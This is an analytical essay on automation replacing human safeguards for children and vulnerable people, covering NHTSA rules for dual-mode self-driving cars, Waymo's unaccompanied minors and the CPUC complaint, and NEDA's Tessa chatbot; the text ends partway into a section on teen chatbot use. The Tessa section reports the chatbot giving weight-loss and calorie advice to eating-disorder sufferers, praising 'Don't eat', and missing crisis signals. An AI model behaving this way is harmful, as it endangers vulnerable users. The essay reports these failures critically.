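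A sensor that measures size is a poor way to judge age. An adult could prove their age another way, such as by entering a code. That would help a short adult who owns the car, but a parent in a hurry could enter the same code for a child.

Ford's idea of ignoring the steering wheel also needs a sensor, which would make the same mistakes, but they would matter less. A short adult could still travel, and would only lose the ability to take over the steering while the car was driving itself. This control is worth considering even when detection is unreliable, as long as the car doesn't need help from the person in the seat.

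NHTSA could not simply adopt the companies' alternatives, because they were outside the scope of what it had proposed. It also doubted that air bag protections would be enough, since the steering wheel would still be in front of the child. The notice lists what the agency wanted to know before making a rule:

- Would an infant in a rear-facing child seat be adequately protected in front of a steering wheel if the air bag was off?
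- Would a child in a forward-facing seat be adequately protected there, with the air bag either off or inflating in a low-risk way?
- How should laboratories compare a child's protection in the driver's seat with that in the passenger seat?
- Parents learn to put children in the back. How often would they put them behind the controls anyway?

NHTSA planned research on other rules that would let the car move with a child in the driver's seat. It was interested in a test that sets off the driver's air bag near an out-of-position child, like the passenger-side test. It also wanted to know whether the steering wheel alone makes the seat unreasonably dangerous for a properly seated child.

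NHTSA was probably right to drop the ban, given what it knew in 2022. A rule that kept some adults from using a car would have been hard to defend when the agency could not say how much danger it prevented, and few if any families owned a car that could make whole trips by itself. But the remaining protection for children is weak. The notice says that people behind the controls of a dual-mode car will have the same protection as drivers have today, which is protection for an adult. A three-year-old's safety in that seat depends on a parent knowing and following NHTSA's advice. Home elevator owners were in a similar position, although parents are more likely to have heard the relevant advice, that small children belong in the back of a car.

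A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the controls fold away. While they are stowed, the seat has to meet the passenger requirements, and a child sitting there has no steering wheel in front of them. This design doesn't need a sensor to estimate the occupant's age, but it may not be simple to build, since NHTSA listed the change between stowed and usable controls as a subject for research in 2020.

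### From 2022 to December 2026

NHTSA has continued to study how its standards apply to self-driving cars. In December 2025, its *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comment on a four-volume review of 81 standards, conducted with help from outside experts. In the notice, NHTSA acknowledges that it historically wrote its standards assuming a human driver, and asks whether new issues have come up since the research. The notice does not mention children in the driver's seat.

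NHTSA also published a study that used computer models to examine how unconventional seating positions and directions might affect children in a crash. This matters for cabins with seats that face sideways or backward, which the 2022 rule did not cover. Dual-mode cars raise different questions, because the seat is in its usual place and the danger comes from what is in front of it.

The 2026 rulemakings mostly concern cars without controls. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed to drop its windshield defrosting and wiping requirements for such cars, since nobody needs to see out to drive them. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would also drop the requirement that these cars display which gear they are in. In June, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* described a plan to remove the brake pedal requirement for vehicles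 that only a computer will ever drive. This was the fifth update in the series, and the agency later gave the public another 30 days to comment.

These proposals are based on whether a piece of equipment still has a purpose when nobody is driving. That is a sensible way to find requirements that have become useless, but it works less well for finding protections that have become necessary because somebody new is in the seat. The 2022 rule both excused cars without a steering wheel from the standards on steering columns and added child protection for the left front seat.

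NHTSA has also let one company sell cars without controls before the standards change. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a robotaxi with no brake pedal because no human is supposed to drive it. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), the company applied in August 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including FMVSS 208. It had to show that following every standard would keep it from selling a car that is at least as safe overall as one that meets them all.

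NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years, starting July 31, 2026, and will issue operating authorizations that may expand as the technology matures. Smart Cities Dive reports that the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year and is the agency's first of this kind. In the same series of actions, NHTSA said it would streamline the application process for other companies.

The legal test for the exemption compares overall levels of safety, so a reviewer would still need to assess the risk to children separately, including those who ride without an adult. But a car that never has a steering wheel at least avoids the dual-mode problem, because it has no controls for a child to sit behind.

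Tesla's Cybercab could end up with or without manual controls. Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026) reports that Tesla first designed it without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2025 the chair of Tesla's board said the company would add them if regulations required it, and people have since seen test prototypes with both. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that requiring manual controls makes no sense in a vehicle that no human will ever drive.

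Removing the requirement for driving controls could better protect a child in the left front seat. In a Cybercab without controls, that seat would have to meet the passenger rules, including tests with child dummies. If Tesla has to fit a fixed wheel and pedals to satisfy older standards, the seat becomes a driver's seat and loses that protection, even if the computer does all the driving.

Carscoops thinks Tesla would do better to build both versions, so that private buyers could drive the car some of the time and send it out as a taxi when they don't need it. The owner may know that children should not sit behind the wheel, but would not be in the car when it picked up another family. A parent with three children and not enough room in the back might well put one of them in the driver's seat.

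## Driverless taxis and children travelling alone

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other American cities. California bars anyone under 18 from riding in one without an adult, but parents send their children alone anyway, and some minors have their own accounts. A human driver would usually notice that the passenger was a child. Waymo makes account holders confirm that they are adults and checks riders with a camera, but it generally believes riders who claim to be 18. A union that represents Uber and Lyft drivers has asked the state to penalise Waymo, and the case appears to be still open as of early December 2026.

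### What drivers were supposed to notice

Besides driving, a taxi driver decides whom to let in. The driver's gatekeeping and recovery work can include turning away a small child, telling quarrelling passengers to calm down, and helping a frail person out at the destination.

In 2016 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers for hire, asked ride-hailing companies how they kept unaccompanied minors out of their cars. The replies from Uber and Lyft are exhibits in *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), which the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed with its case against Waymo. Both companies required customers to be at least 18 and to agree to terms that said so, much as Waymo does now. But both also relied on the driver. Uber told drivers they could ask the age of a rider who looked too young and cancel the trip. Lyft told them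 to ask each rider's name and compare it with the one in the app, which also showed the account holder's picture. Drivers could then report the account.

Uber also expected drivers to use some judgement. It wrote that a driver who found a child alone at a bad time of day, or in a neighbourhood that seemed unsafe, might reasonably decide to take the child and report the trip afterwards. Uber said it would treat the report as a mitigating factor.

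The plans were written for a regulator and give no figures on how many children drivers turned away. A driver who cancels a trip presumably loses the fare, which is a reason not to ask a passenger's age. Waymo says there is a record of ride-hailing drivers carrying minors against the rules, so drivers were probably unreliable at keeping children out. But when a driver did let a child in, there was at least an adult in the car who could help if something went wrong, whereas a child who gets past the check in a driverless taxi is alone.

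### The 2020 rule and its two wordings

The CPUC set the terms for paid driverless taxi service in November 2020. Its draft decision prohibited carrying unaccompanied minors. Waymo asked for narrower wording that would only limit who could charter (book) a car. The commission refused, and SEIU (2026) quotes its answer in a legal brief: "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle." The commission explained that Waymo's wording would create a loophole by letting an adult book a car and send a child in it alone.

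However, the numbered orders at the end of the decision are worded differently. Paragraph 7(k) requires companies to ensure that their service "is available only to be chartered by adults 18 years and older", but does not mention who rides. Waymo's defence depends largely on this paragraph.

The decision also requires each company to have a passenger safety plan, which is the closest thing to a safety case in this dispute. The plan must cover topics including hostile people, getting in and out safely, contacting the company during a ride, and the needs of disabled passengers. Unaccompanied children are not on the list, presumably because the commission did not expect them to ride. Waymo's plan requires an adult account holder to accompany riders under 18.

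### From newspaper reports to a complaint

By 2025 the condition was no longer true. That August, the CPUC (2025) opened a new rulemaking on driverless cars that included policies on unaccompanied minors. In the opening order, it cited news reports of parents putting children in the cars alone and noted that existing rules did not allow this.

More detailed reports followed in January 2026. The New York Times described children riding alone across Los Angeles, and the San Francisco Chronicle reported that parents there had found they were unlikely to get caught. On January 9, Waymo acknowledged in the rulemaking that it knew adults were booking rides for minors, and said those adults were breaking its terms of service.

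On January 30, Waymo asked the commission to lift the ban. According to SEIU's *Formal Complaint Form* (2026), it wanted no minimum age and no requirement to submit training materials. The union had asked for an evidentiary hearing on Waymo's existing conduct. Waymo replied on February 13 that a rulemaking was the wrong place to judge one company's alleged violations, and that the commission had other enforcement procedures.

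The union then used one of those procedures. SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo* dates the filing to March 17, but the document is stamped March 27. The complaint asks for fines, including $5,000 for each future violation, and for checks that every ride includes an adult. It also asks the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit until the company shows that it will comply.

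The union openly acknowledges its commercial interest in the outcome, arguing in its complaint that Waymo is capturing "a potentially lucrative market" that its members cannot enter. Stone (2026), in *Rideshare drivers say Waymo is giving rides to unaccompanied kids*, quotes Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft: "They should follow the same rule that we follow!" The drivers' situation has since changed somewhat, because in June Uber relaunched a service for teenagers in Los Angeles that drivers can join after a background check and extra training.

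The complaint also argues on safety grounds that a lone child might get out of a stopped car into traffic or be unable to deal with a breakdown. The union represents school crossing guards, some of whom report near misses with Waymo cars, and many of its members are parents. It does not represent any parents' organisation, and its lawyer told the CPUC that he did not know whether members had carried minors themselves. The allegation could still be true, and Waymo admits its central fact.

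### How Waymo checks for children

On May 1, CPUC staff reviewing Waymo's request to expand in California asked the company for more information about how it prevented children from riding alone. Waymo responded on May 15. On May 28 it answered the union's complaint, admitting that unaccompanied minors had used its cars but denying that this broke the law.

Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, explained the procedure at a hearing on June 30, recorded in CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026):

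1. Account holders confirm that they are at least 18.
2. At the beginning of each ride, a camera check flags riders who look like unaccompanied minors, and further review follows.
3. A rider-support agent may call the car and ask the rider's age. If the rider claims to be over 18, the inquiry normally ends there, although the agent has discretion to flag the rider anyway.
4. If the agent establishes that a child is alone, Waymo contacts the account holder. An adult who booked the ride gets a warning the first time and a suspension the second time. If the account belongs to the minor, Waymo suspends it immediately.

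The two judges were sceptical. Leah Goldberg asked about a 12-year-old riding to "Acme Middle School" who says yes when asked if they are 18. Anthony Colbert then asked what Waymo knows in that case. Stoddard agreed that Waymo can see inside the car and knows where it is going, and said he believed Waymo has this information before the ride starts.

Waymo has most of the information that a driver would use. The phone call is the weak point because the agent relies on an answer from someone who has a good reason to lie. Accepting the answer protects adults who look young. If they are flagged by mistake, they only have a short conversation with the agent, whereas NHTSA's abandoned proposal for the driver's seat would have made them lose the whole trip. But Waymo could ask for more than a yes when the other evidence points to a child. A short teacher might also be travelling to a middle school,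 and an agent could probably sort that out with one or two more questions.

Timing also matters, because a child Waymo refuses outside their own front door can go back inside, but refusing the same child at night on the way home from a party may leave them somewhere more dangerous than the car. Uber described the second situation in 2016. A sensible procedure would focus mainly on checks before departure, and let an agent finish the trip and deal with the account afterwards.

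The hearing did not establish how common these rides are. Stoddard could not give a number and objected that the union's word "routinely" was vague. The union had asked Waymo for the data on June 9 but had no figures of its own. Waymo also could not say that day how many rider-support agents it employs, which left unclear how much attention each flagged ride gets.

### What the regulator has decided

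On August 14, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which allows driverless service in more of Northern and Southern California and the use of a new vehicle, the Ojai. The disposition describes in general terms Waymo's measures to prevent minors from riding alone: age requirements for accounts, detection in the car, and enforcement of the terms of service. Staff found Waymo's supplement "responsive" to their request and the safety plan complete.

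The approval includes no finding that the measures work. Staff checked whether the plan covered the topics in the 2020 decision and left policy questions to the rulemaking. This kind of review can find a missing section, but a plan may be complete even if one of its conditions is regularly false. In this case staff had noticed the problem and asked about it, but the approval document gives no detection rate or count of children found.

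A week later, CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) set out the issues in the complaint:

- Does the union have standing, and has it shown an injury to identifiable members?
- Did Waymo violate paragraph 7(k), and if so, can the CPUC grant the union's remedies in a complaint case?
- Are there safety issues in carrying unaccompanied minors, and should this case address them?
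- Have the union's own members done the same thing?

The union has the better argument about what the CPUC meant in 2020. Waymo proposed its current reading of the rule then, and the commission explicitly rejected it. In October 2025, Waymo itself called the rule a "blanket prohibition". Waymo's argument about the text still has some force, because companies are entitled to know what conduct will lead to a fine, and the numbered order mentions only chartering. Waymo also argues that it cannot be strictly liable for rides it did not know about. The union replies that Waymo knew about the practice in general and failed to take reasonable steps.

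Even if the union wins this argument, it may not get better age checks, because under the August order, new rules are not appropriate relief in a complaint case. They belong in the rulemaking, where the proposed *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026) leaves unaccompanied minors to a later decision. CPUC published the proposal on September 4, and commissioners could vote on it as early as October 8.

Waymo had also moved to dismiss the complaint, and it served its final reply on August 6 (Waymo, 2026). As of early December, there appears to be no ruling on the motion or the complaint, and no later decision on minors. Under the August schedule, opening briefs on the complaint are due on December 7 and replies on December 23, with a decision within 60 days after that, by late February 2027.

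### Why parents do it

Some parents think their child is safer in a driverless car than with a stranger. This is reasonable to weigh, because a driver can harass a child, drive drunk, or look at a phone, and a driverless car removes these risks. In Waymo's published crash comparisons, its cars also have substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. For a 16-year-old leaving a party, the realistic alternative may be getting driven by another 16-year-old.

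Supporters of lifting the ban also point to public transport. Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026) quotes Drummond Hansen, who told a panel discussion that children already travel alone on buses and on BART, the Bay Area's rail network. The comparison is partly fair, since a ban on driverless taxis can push a child towards other ways of travelling alone. But a bus has a driver, and usually other adults who would notice a child in trouble. A child riding alone in a Waymo avoids troublesome strangers but has no adult nearby to help.

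Both arguments are stronger for teenagers than for small children. A 15-year-old can probably phone for help, fasten a seat belt and wait in a stopped car. An eight-year-old might not do any of these, and could also climb into the driver's seat, where the air bag is designed for adults. A single rule for everyone under 18 treats these two children the same way, and so would allowing children of any age to ride alone.

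### The privacy cost of checking

In its 2016 plan, Uber objected to identity checks because riders would have to show drivers their full name, home address and date of birth. It also cited a 2006 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, which estimated that as many as 11% of US citizens had no government-issued photo ID. These people were more likely to be old, poor or from a minority. Uber was defending its own business, but the objection applies to driverless taxis too. A company could check documents only once, when somebody opens an account, but that wouldn't stop a parent from booking a car and sending a child alone.

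To catch that parent, Waymo has to look inside the car. A taxi driver also looks at passengers, but a camera check can leave a record, and it subjects every adult to the check to find a small number of children. The union's proposal to verify that the account holder is aboard would avoid guessing anyone's age, but Waymo would have to identify people instead. The proposal might also make booking a car for an elderly relative harder.

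Despite these drawbacks, operators could still check for children travelling alone. Waymo already examines riders' appearance at the start of each ride, so also using the destination would reveal little new to it. Requiring a face scan or an identity document for each trip would be a much larger step, and hard to justify without knowing how many children ride alone and what happens to them.

### What is known about injuries

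The union's complaint cites a collision on January 23, 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, and more than 20 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. These are reasons to examine how the cars drive near children, but the same things could happen with an adult passenger or an empty car. The complaint does not identify any child hurt while riding alone in a Waymo.

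Children have been riding alone in driverless taxis since at least 2025, so the lack of a reported injury is mildly reassuring. It is hard to take more reassurance from it because no one has published the number of rides. Ten thousand rides without a serious injury, for example, would reveal little about a risk of one in a hundred thousand. Collision statistics could also miss the events that matter most, such as a child getting out at the wrong place or being too frightened to answer a support agent.

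A regulator would need the number of lone riders by age, the share that the camera check catches, and what happened on those trips. Waymo presumably has some of this information, but its records would undercount children who told an agent they were 18, the ones the current procedure fails to catch.

### Two rides in the summer of 2026

An incident in Santa Monica shows how hard it is to supervise young passengers from a distance. Pearl (2026), in *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended*, describes young riders who squeezed out of the windows of a moving Waymo there on June 19. A witness thought one of the boys was eight or nine years old. The Los Angeles Times reported that a witness alerted the company but the car did not stop. The account was later suspended.

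Waymo intervened more forcefully in the second case. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports allegations that two 15-year-olds drank alcohol in a Waymo and fired toy guns out of it. The company disabled the car and called the police, who detained the teenagers in San Mateo, California.

Calling the police may have been justified, since officers and passers-by can mistake a toy gun for a real one. But a driver would probably have first told the passengers to stop, and could have pulled over or taken them home. An agent can also talk to riders, but teenagers may find a voice from a loudspeaker easy to ignore. The remaining options are to let the ride continue, stop the car, or send somebody. Stopping also has risks if the passengers are children and the street is busy.

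The police call worries privacy advocates for a different reason. Passengers may think of a driverless car as private, although the company can watch them and report what it sees. Knowing this may lead some teenagers to behave better, but others may avoid pressing the help button after drinking, when an automated ride home is most useful.

### Admitting teenagers openly

Waymo introduced accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix in July 2025 and has also offered them in Nashville. A parent links the teenager's account to their own and can follow the trip live. Specially trained support agents can help the teenager and bring the parent into the conversation.

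Teen accounts replace some of what a driver did and give teenagers less reason to lie about their age. In California, a 15-year-old has to pass as an adult to take a Waymo home alone, so if the car breaks down, the support agent may not know that the passenger is a child. With a teen account, the agent knows from the start and has a parent's contact details. Waymo can also set different rules for these riders, which it cannot do if they pose as adults.

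Uber's teen service in California keeps the human driver, who is background-checked and trained, and adds real-time tracking. The driver is an adult who can respond to trouble, but also a stranger, whom some parents want to avoid. It would be worth comparing this service with the driverless one if both companies published injuries and interrupted trips per ride for the same age groups.

Teen accounts still need a lower age limit, and some families will ignore it. A parent who now sends a 12-year-old alone could still do so on an older sibling's account. It is also harder to tell a 13-year-old from a 14-year-old by camera than an eight-year-old from an adult. On balance, the Phoenix arrangement seems better than a ban that many parents ignore, provided that Waymo enforces the limit and the regulator sees the results. California has not yet decided what conditions it would set. In its April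 2026 scoping order, the CPUC asked what qualifications, reporting and safety protocols a company should have before its cars carry an unaccompanied minor.

### A school shuttle and a power cut

Regulators can act much faster when a company openly puts children in a driverless vehicle. In October 2018, NHTSA ordered the transport company Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren in a driverless shuttle at Babcock Ranch, Florida. The agency had allowed Transdev to import the shuttle temporarily for testing and demonstrations, not for school transport. NHTSA acted before any injury, even though the shuttle was slow and had an attendant aboard. It was also dealing with one operator and an announced service, whereas children in California ride on individual bookings, made from accounts that mostly look like any other adult's.

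Like children travelling alone, first responders have ended up in a role that a human driver would have filled. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets, and first responders had to move some of them. Police officers and firefighters are trained adults, but moving taxis is not their job, and a large power cut is a bad time to give them more work. San Diego's public transport agency cited the outage when it opposed Waymo's expansion, because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys.

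The CPUC's May request to Waymo also covered rider safety during such disruptions. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, since July 1, 2026, companies running driverless cars must maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency responders and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. These measures should save time when a car is in the way, although somebody may still have to move it. If a child is alone inside, the responder also has to find out who is responsible for the child, and the adult on the account may be across the city.

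## A chatbot in place of an eating-disorder helpline

In March 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest US nonprofit in its field, told its helpline staff that it would close the service and move to a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had tested Tessa on young women who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Many people who contacted the helpline were already ill, and some were suicidal. On May 30, NEDA took Tessa offline because the chatbot had given weight-loss advice. A software change probably produced that advice, but Tessa would have been a poor substitute for the helpline even if it had never given it.

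### What the trial found

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that built Tessa with funding from NEDA. They started from an older online course that worked better with a human moderator, but paying moderators made it too expensive to offer widely. Tessa took over part of the moderator's job by leading users through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as critical comments, exercise and bingeing, using replies the researchers had written in advance.

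The team's trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk either to use Tessa or to go on a waiting list. Their average age was 21, according to The Hospitalist (2022). The researchers followed both groups for six months:

| Outcome, Tessa compared with waiting list | 3 months | 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern about weight and shape | Lower (d = −0.20) | Lower (d = −0.19) |
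| Belief that thin is ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Lower (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The d values give the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it means the average Tessa user did better than about 58% of the waiting group. The last row may matter more. If 80% of the waiting group had stayed free of an eating disorder (an invented figure), the six-month result would mean that about 89% of Tessa's users did. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 1.26 to 3.59, so the real benefit could be much smaller or larger.

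This is a good result for a cheap automated course. But Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, called the design "very preliminary" because comparing Tessa with a waiting list only shows whether it is better than nothing. So the trial could not show how Tessa compared with a staffed helpline.

### Who could not take part

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial was open only to women aged 18 to 30 who screened as at risk for an eating disorder. It excluded those who screened positive for a clinical disorder or a subclinical one, which falls just short of a diagnosis. The trial's results fit these rules because they concern whether women without a disorder remained free of one. The screening questionnaire detects about 90% of anorexia cases but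 only 55% of purging disorder cases, so a few women with eating disorders probably enrolled anyway.

The exclusion made sense because a course cannot prevent a disorder that someone already has. The researchers gave the women they turned away information about treatment, including how to reach NEDA's helpline. When NEDA decided to close the helpline, it removed a service the researchers had relied on for these women.

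NEDA began offering Tessa on its website in February 2022, and accounts differ on who it was meant for. Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist that month that it would be for people who screened positive for an eating disorder or were at high risk. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA offered it to at-risk visitors but not to people it deemed to have an eating disorder. Even if NEDA had such a rule, apparently anyone could open a chat by the spring of 2023.

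### Who contacted the helpline

Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA's managers said contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, and that many of the people getting in touch were suicidal, suffering abuse or having a medical emergency. Abbie Harper, one of the paid staff, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that calls about suicide, self-harm and child protection had nearly tripled. Two volunteers each remembered an 11-year-old girl who had contacted them.

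A questionnaire on NEDA's website gives a better idea of how ill the site's visitors were. D'Adamo, Smolar and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder*, analysed the answers of 50,082 US adults who completed it in 2022. About 86% screened positive for an eating disorder. Only 9.6% were, like the women in the trial, at risk but without a probable disorder. At most 6% of respondents were both in that group and under 35, and the trial's upper age limit was 30.

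About 37% of respondents reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. The figure was 28.5% even in the at-risk group, so a chatbot for that group also needs a reliable way to respond to suicidal users.

People who fill in a questionnaire may differ from people who contact a helpline, and this sample left out children. Still, the helpline's users were probably not much healthier than the respondents. NEDA was collecting these answers throughout 2022, so before planning the change it could have checked how closely its visitors resembled the women in the trial.

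### What the helpline workers did

NEDA ran the helpline with five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers. Their accounts describe several kinds of work:

- They handled crises. Paid staff monitored every emergency and took over the conversation from a volunteer if necessary.
- They referred people to treatment, which NEDA regarded as the helpline's main purpose.
- They dealt with signs of self-harm and child abuse. NEDA's managers said the law now required the organisation to report these.
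- They explained and reassured. One of the 11-year-olds was afraid to tell her parents, and a volunteer suggested how she could teach them about eating disorders.
- They noticed things that callers did not say directly. Many volunteers had recovered from eating disorders themselves, and Harper thought this helped them understand callers.

The evidence for the last item is the weakest because it comes from the workers' own descriptions, and nobody seems to have measured how often they caught a hidden problem. It is easier to show that Tessa was bad at catching them. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user in Chan and colleagues' study answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on their hard work. The researchers changed the reply to a neutral thank-you but acknowledged that the new reply still did not address the plan to stop eating.

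Tessa had a crisis module that reacted to certain phrases. It activated nine times among 2,409 users. At least one activation was a false alarm, in which a woman wrote that she was "only hurting myself" by talking negatively about her body, and Tessa asked if she had thought about taking her life. A Gizmodo reporter later got no response to "I hate my body". A message about self-harm started the module, but when the reporter replied with a question, Tessa answered "That is good to hear" and restarted from its introduction.

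The helpline had serious weaknesses too. It could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, said the volunteers had no crisis training and that people in crisis should contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line. This is a fair point, and NEDA did not propose to send suicidal callers to Tessa. But people in crisis do not always contact a crisis line. One of the 11-year-olds described a bad conversation with her parents, and the volunteer found that she was also suicidal. Somebody has to recognise that a caller is suicidal before referring them to 988.

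NEDA closed the helpline mainly because its users had become too ill for volunteers to handle. This was also a reason not to rely on a chatbot that researchers had tested only on people who were less ill.

### The change in the software

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa suggested healthy eating habits and, when she asked for more detail, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which withdrew Tessa less than 24 hours later.

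The version of Tessa in the trial could only send prewritten replies. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, who headed NEDA, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Neither side appears to have published the contract.

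The generative feature probably wrote the advice to Maxwell. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that AI-generated answers carried disclaimers, and cited the weight-loss advice's recommendation to see a healthcare provider as an example. Thompson also said the experts who built Tessa would never have scripted such advice. Scripted text could also cause problems. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text was prewritten, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it.

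Chan and colleagues had recommended regular reviews of the transcripts even after the program was finished, since any change could introduce new faults. Their own reviews covered more than 52,000 user comments and took at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. Anyone who had continued these reviews after the upgrade would probably have noticed replies that nobody had written.

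### How much each change explains

The software and the users could each differ from the trial, which gives four combinations:

| | Women at risk, without an eating disorder | People who already have one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted Tessa | Small benefits in the trial | Excluded from the trial |
| Tessa with generated replies | No known trial | No known trial; advice to Maxwell |

The software was mostly to blame for the advice. Maxwell would presumably have got the same answer if the helpline had been fully staffed, because no helpline worker was reading Tessa's chats. The snack complaint came months before NEDA announced the helpline's closure. Advice to count calories would also have been bad for the trial's intended users, who were at risk because they worried about their weight.

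The change in users affects both how much harm a bad reply can do and what Tessa could miss. Maxwell said that the advice might sound harmless to most people but that a focus on weight loss "fuels the eating disorder". Restoring the scripted version would have removed the generated diet tips, but Tessa could still have missed crises because it recognised them by keywords, and it would still have given ill people a course meant for prevention.

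However, there is little direct evidence that this second problem harmed anyone, because the planned change had barely begun. NEDA wound down the helpline in May and withdrew Tessa at the end of that month. Most of the people known to have complained were testing Tessa, not looking for help, and Cass said that news coverage of the closure had brought many testers to the site. The evidence that Tessa was unsuitable for helpline users is strong but indirect, since it comes from comparing the two populations and from Tessa's earlier mistakes.

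### Was Tessa a replacement?

Fitzsimmons-Craft said that Tessa was "never intended to be a 1:1 replacement for the helpline", as Complex reported. This fits the design of the trial and her comments to WHYY that Tessa was a tool for learning strategies and would not provide a "listening ear" as the helpline had.

NEDA's position is harder to accept. On June 7, Thompson said that people had confused two separate decisions, about the helpline and about Tessa. But NEDA's leaders had told people to expect Tessa in the helpline's place, even if they did not think of it as an equivalent service. On March 31 the board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa", and an email to volunteers the same day described a pivot to Tessa as an automated resource for individuals and families.

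### The union dispute

The helpline staff voted 4–0 to form a union, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections, certified the result on March 27 (NLRB, *National Eating Disorders Association*, 2023). Four days later, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs.

The staff called this retaliation, while NEDA denied any connection and pointed to the long waits, its legal liability and rising insurance costs. No one ruled on who was right. A separate record, NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), shows that an individual filed a charge on May 8 and the agency approved its withdrawal on May 31. Meisenzahl (2023) reports that the union and the staff decided to negotiate severance pay instead of pursuing a case. The problems NEDA cited were real, but the timing is suspicious, and both motives could have played a part.

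The dispute also matters for safety because the staff knew what callers needed. Harper told Meisenzahl that they had struggled to get NEDA to provide better training for suicidal callers, information that would have been useful to anyone planning a chatbot. NEDA invited the volunteers to test Tessa. One of them, Faith Fischetti, tried it on her own and got links unrelated to her questions. She suggested keeping both services, with a chatbot to screen people at any hour and humans to talk to them. This would have cost more than Tessa alone but kept a person available for those the trial had excluded.

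NEDA ended up with neither a helpline nor a chatbot, although it kept its online questionnaire and a map of resources. Thompson said that Tessa, the chatbot, would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content.

### Later studies of people who are already ill

Some newer studies include people with eating disorders. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a scripted chatbot with 60 people aged 16 or over who were waiting for treatment. This population is much closer to the helpline's than Tessa's was, but the trial is too small to rule out uncommon harms. If 30 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in ten.

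Tessa's developers have also turned to chatbots for people who are ill. *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues) tested a chatbot that encourages people with eating disorders to seek care after an online screen. This is a narrower job than a helpline's, but it is close to the referral work that NEDA considered central. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had used a scripted chatbot outside a trial, which can show who uses one when nobody screens them.

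None of these studies was designed to test a chatbot on people in acute crisis. This gap matters beyond eating disorders because many people now turn to general chatbots for emotional support. Fitzsimmons-Craft is also leading a prevention trial for 13- to 17-year-olds, which again excludes anyone with a clinical or subclinical eating disorder, according to the registry entry copied by Syfrah. The two 11-year-olds who contacted NEDA's helpline would have been too young for this trial and probably too ill to qualify.

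## Companion and general chatbots used by teenagers

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, and some ask one about problems they might otherwise have taken to an adult. These chatbots did not replace paid staff, unlike the one that took over from NEDA's helpline workers. But a teacher or school counsellor can see that they are talking to a child, while a chatbot usually has only the user's text as evidence of age. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, claiming that the companies' chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths. Both companies now try to identify younger users and treat them differently, with patchy results so far. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 and is selling its platform.

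### Whether anyone left a role

A fair objection is that a chatbot is a new product and did not replace anyone in a role. A 15-year-old who types to a chatbot at two in the morning might otherwise have talked to nobody. Human helpers also have limits, since counsellors can miss signs of distress and forum moderators, like chatbots, see only text.

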